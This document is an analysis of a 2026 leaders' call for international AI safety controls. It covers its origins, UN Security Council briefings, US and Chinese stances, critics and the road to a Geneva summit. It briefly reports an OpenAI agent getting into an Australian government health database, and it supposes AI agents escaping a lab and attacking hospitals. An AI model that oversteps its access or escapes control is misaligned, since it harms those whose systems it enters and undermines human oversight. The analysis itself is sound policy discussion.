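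The text stayed open for others to join. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by 30 October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

### Did advocates cause the call?

The best evidence on this comes from Støre. By 16 September he had told the Norwegian news agency NTB that warnings from the heads of three big American AI companies had led him to contact colleagues abroad. He added that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. His remarks appear in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He gave the newspaper VG much the same explanation after the launch, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

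The first statement deserves particular weight because Støre made it five days before the launch, when he had less reason to make his account neater. It also fits the dates, since Amodei published his essay on 12 September and Støre was calling other governments within four days.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes how the group came together. Støre said he texted Canada's Mark Carney and got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. By this account, a few leaders who already knew each other put the coalition together by phone. That left little time for consultation, and an advocacy group without a contact in one of those offices would have had almost no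 chance to comment.

The idea of an institution was older and had come partly from industry. In June, company heads proposed an international forum for AI standards to G7 leaders. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that Carney had likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Carney had chaired that board, through which large economies coordinate their financial rules. It relies on cooperation and peer pressure, and its decisions have no legal force. By September he was proposing a similar body for "technology stability".

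Støre compared the new institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Such a body would be much stronger, and the words "enable verification" could describe either model. Campaigners have often made the nuclear comparison, but OpenAI's leaders also suggested something similar for superintelligence in 2023, and in June of that year Guterres said he was open to the idea.

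If an advocacy group had drafted the call, it would probably still contain some of the group's usual requests. The table compares the leaders' text with the red lines call and with the demands the Future of Life Institute published three days later.

| | Red lines call, 2025 | Leaders' call, 2026 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | An international agreement | Testing, common standards and a possible institution | Immediate national laws |
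| Prohibitions | Yes, for governments to define | None | A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself |
| Approval before release | Not specified | Independent evaluation | A licence before development and another before release |
| Penalties | "Robust enforcement" | None | Liability, including criminal liability for executives, and exclusion from markets |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None | Immediately |

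The leaders' text has no red lines, pause or licences, and it doesn't mention superintelligence. The measures it does include, such as outside testing and incident reports, appear in advocates' proposals but also in Amodei's essay and the companies' own plans. The comparison therefore shows no phrase or request in the text that is unique to advocates.

Advocates may still have had an indirect effect. Støre was responding partly to people inside the companies, some of whom came from the movement that had warned about AI for years. The NTB report cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest severe-risk groups. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had also signed an appeal to slow development.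 It is a reasonable guess, though very hard to test, that advocates persuaded some of these employees over many years and so contributed to the warnings that moved Støre.

The effects of the incidents and the company warnings are difficult to separate. The attack on Hugging Face may have kept Amodei's essay from being dismissed as another prediction from an executive with a commercial interest, and the essay may have kept the attack from being left to cyber-security agencies. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) names both as the reasons AI had become a major topic at the General Assembly. Most likely, the incidents made the warnings believable, the warnings prompted Støre to act, and years of advocacy had already made international control a familiar idea. Of these causes, the advocacy has the least direct evidence.

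### Company heads at the Security Council

France's foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the leaders' call two days earlier, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

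Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Council. When the Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, Anthropic sent its co-founder Jack Clark. Three years later, two of the largest companies sent their chief executives, which suggests that the companies and the Council had both changed their view of the subject considerably.

Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei suggested an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as shared evaluations to track progress worldwide. Both wanted a global body to set standards, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which retells the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Delangue called for more transparency from private developers and supported free, downloadable models.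 He also warned against making policy out of fear, although his company had suffered the summer's best-known attack.

The companies were asking for more regulation than their own government would accept, so the usual suspicion that they had come to prevent regulation doesn't quite fit. Self-interest could still explain their position in several ways. Common standards would spare a company from meeting different rules in every country, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would set the leading companies back less than pausing alone. Lehane had said in June that standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, which is an attractive offer but also a reminder of who controls that access.

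The industry did not agree either. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American standards body to which companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Some officials in the Trump administration liked the idea. According to Reporter.gr, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it. Musk was also among the executives who publicly agreed with Amodei in September.

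The Future of Life Institute had access to governments in New York that week on autonomous weapons, a subject it had worked on for more than ten years. It co-sponsored a forum with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross. Ministers at the forum called for treaty talks to begin in November. On frontier AI, Altman and Amodei addressed the ministers in the chamber, while the Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to the week's events with a statement.

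### The United States and China

In his speech to the General Assembly, President Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" of AI control, Global Times reported. He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios had taken the same position in New Delhi in February, so the summer's attack on Hugging Face had not changed American policy on this point.

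China was friendlier towards the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). He also criticised Pax Silica, an American-led effort to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China.

Fu's support commits China to little for now. A framework based on consensus would give both China and the United States a veto, so China would not have to accept any limits that the United States refused. China may sincerely want common rules, but the position also lets it appear cooperative while the United States takes the blame. China's decision not to sign the leaders' call doesn't show whether it is sincere, since it had its own organisation to promote and may not have wanted to join a plan that Western leaders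 had written.

The United States and China did reach a narrower agreement. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced on 25 September that the two governments would alert each other to high-risk AI incidents. They also planned a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

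An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory during a test and attacked American hospitals, officials in Washington might mistake the attack for an act of war unless they were warned. But a channel would not make the escape less likely. Trump told reporters that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time" on AI and that he would rather not integrate their efforts, because America was "leading by a lot". As long as he holds that view, the dialogue is unlikely to produce limits on either country's laboratories.

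### Is the call toothless?

Norwegian experts criticized Støre's AI appeal within a week, Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, said that the appeal had no real power. When NRK asked what an appeal could change, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded the point. But he said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research.

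Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years, but in the meantime the EU and the United States could enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

The argument is particularly awkward for von der Leyen, because her Commission can already enforce the AI Act against frontier developers without anyone's permission at the UN. Most other signatories have no comparable law. Kenya or Iceland could do little to a California company alone, so an appeal and a shared institution may be the most they can get.

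LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers could gain leverage by making access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. These countries would also share testing laboratories and an incident reporting system. Their plan resembles the Future of Life Institute's demand that countries exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, and it could start without the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) takes a similar view of the companies' June proposal and adds that civil society should help set the standards.

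The plan's success depends on whether AI companies need customers in Europe, Canada and Australia more than governments there need the best models for their hospitals, businesses and cyber defences. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company would find it much harder to give up 30 markets at once than one, so a larger coalition would have more bargaining power. But its members would have to stay in it even if the United States threatened tariffs or offered favourable terms to those that left.

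Verification is harder still without the United States and China, the main producers. The General Assembly could start talks on an institution by majority vote, and in February it appointed the scientific panel over American objections. But inspectors cannot visit a laboratory in California or Shanghai unless the host government lets them in. An institution without the two countries could set standards, test models already on the market and collect reports of incidents. It could not verify what either country was training, although the comparison with the nuclear agency implies that it would.

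### What followed, and the Geneva summit of 2027

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than his prime minister's signature required when he told the General Assembly on 27 September that countries should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". He compared the idea with the UN's approach to climate change. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detailed limits to later agreements. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, so such a treaty can produce more specific rules, though the first set took five years.

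Governments and companies did more in separate groups that autumn than through the UN as a whole. The White House reached its voluntary Accord with six companies on 29 September, and Burnham made an international agreement the goal of Britain's G20 presidency. Neither plan gave a role to the institution that the 22 leaders had asked UN members to explore.

Several meetings in 2027 could take up the idea. The Global Dialogue moves to New York, where governments can discuss the panel's findings but not negotiate an institution. Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva in June. G20 leaders meet in November, and the General Assembly is due to review the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September.

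LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive in Geneva with a common safety agenda and a list of red lines. The AI summits have no consensus rule to stop these countries from publishing one, and the leaders who endorsed the September call would be an obvious group to start with. They would need to agree on much more than they have so far, because they would have to name the systems or uses that governments would forbid.

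Advocates will have to make their case well before June. Officials settled the Paris and New Delhi texts before those summits opened. If they do the same for Geneva, they will have a draft by May at the latest, and groups that want red lines in it should talk to them in the winter.
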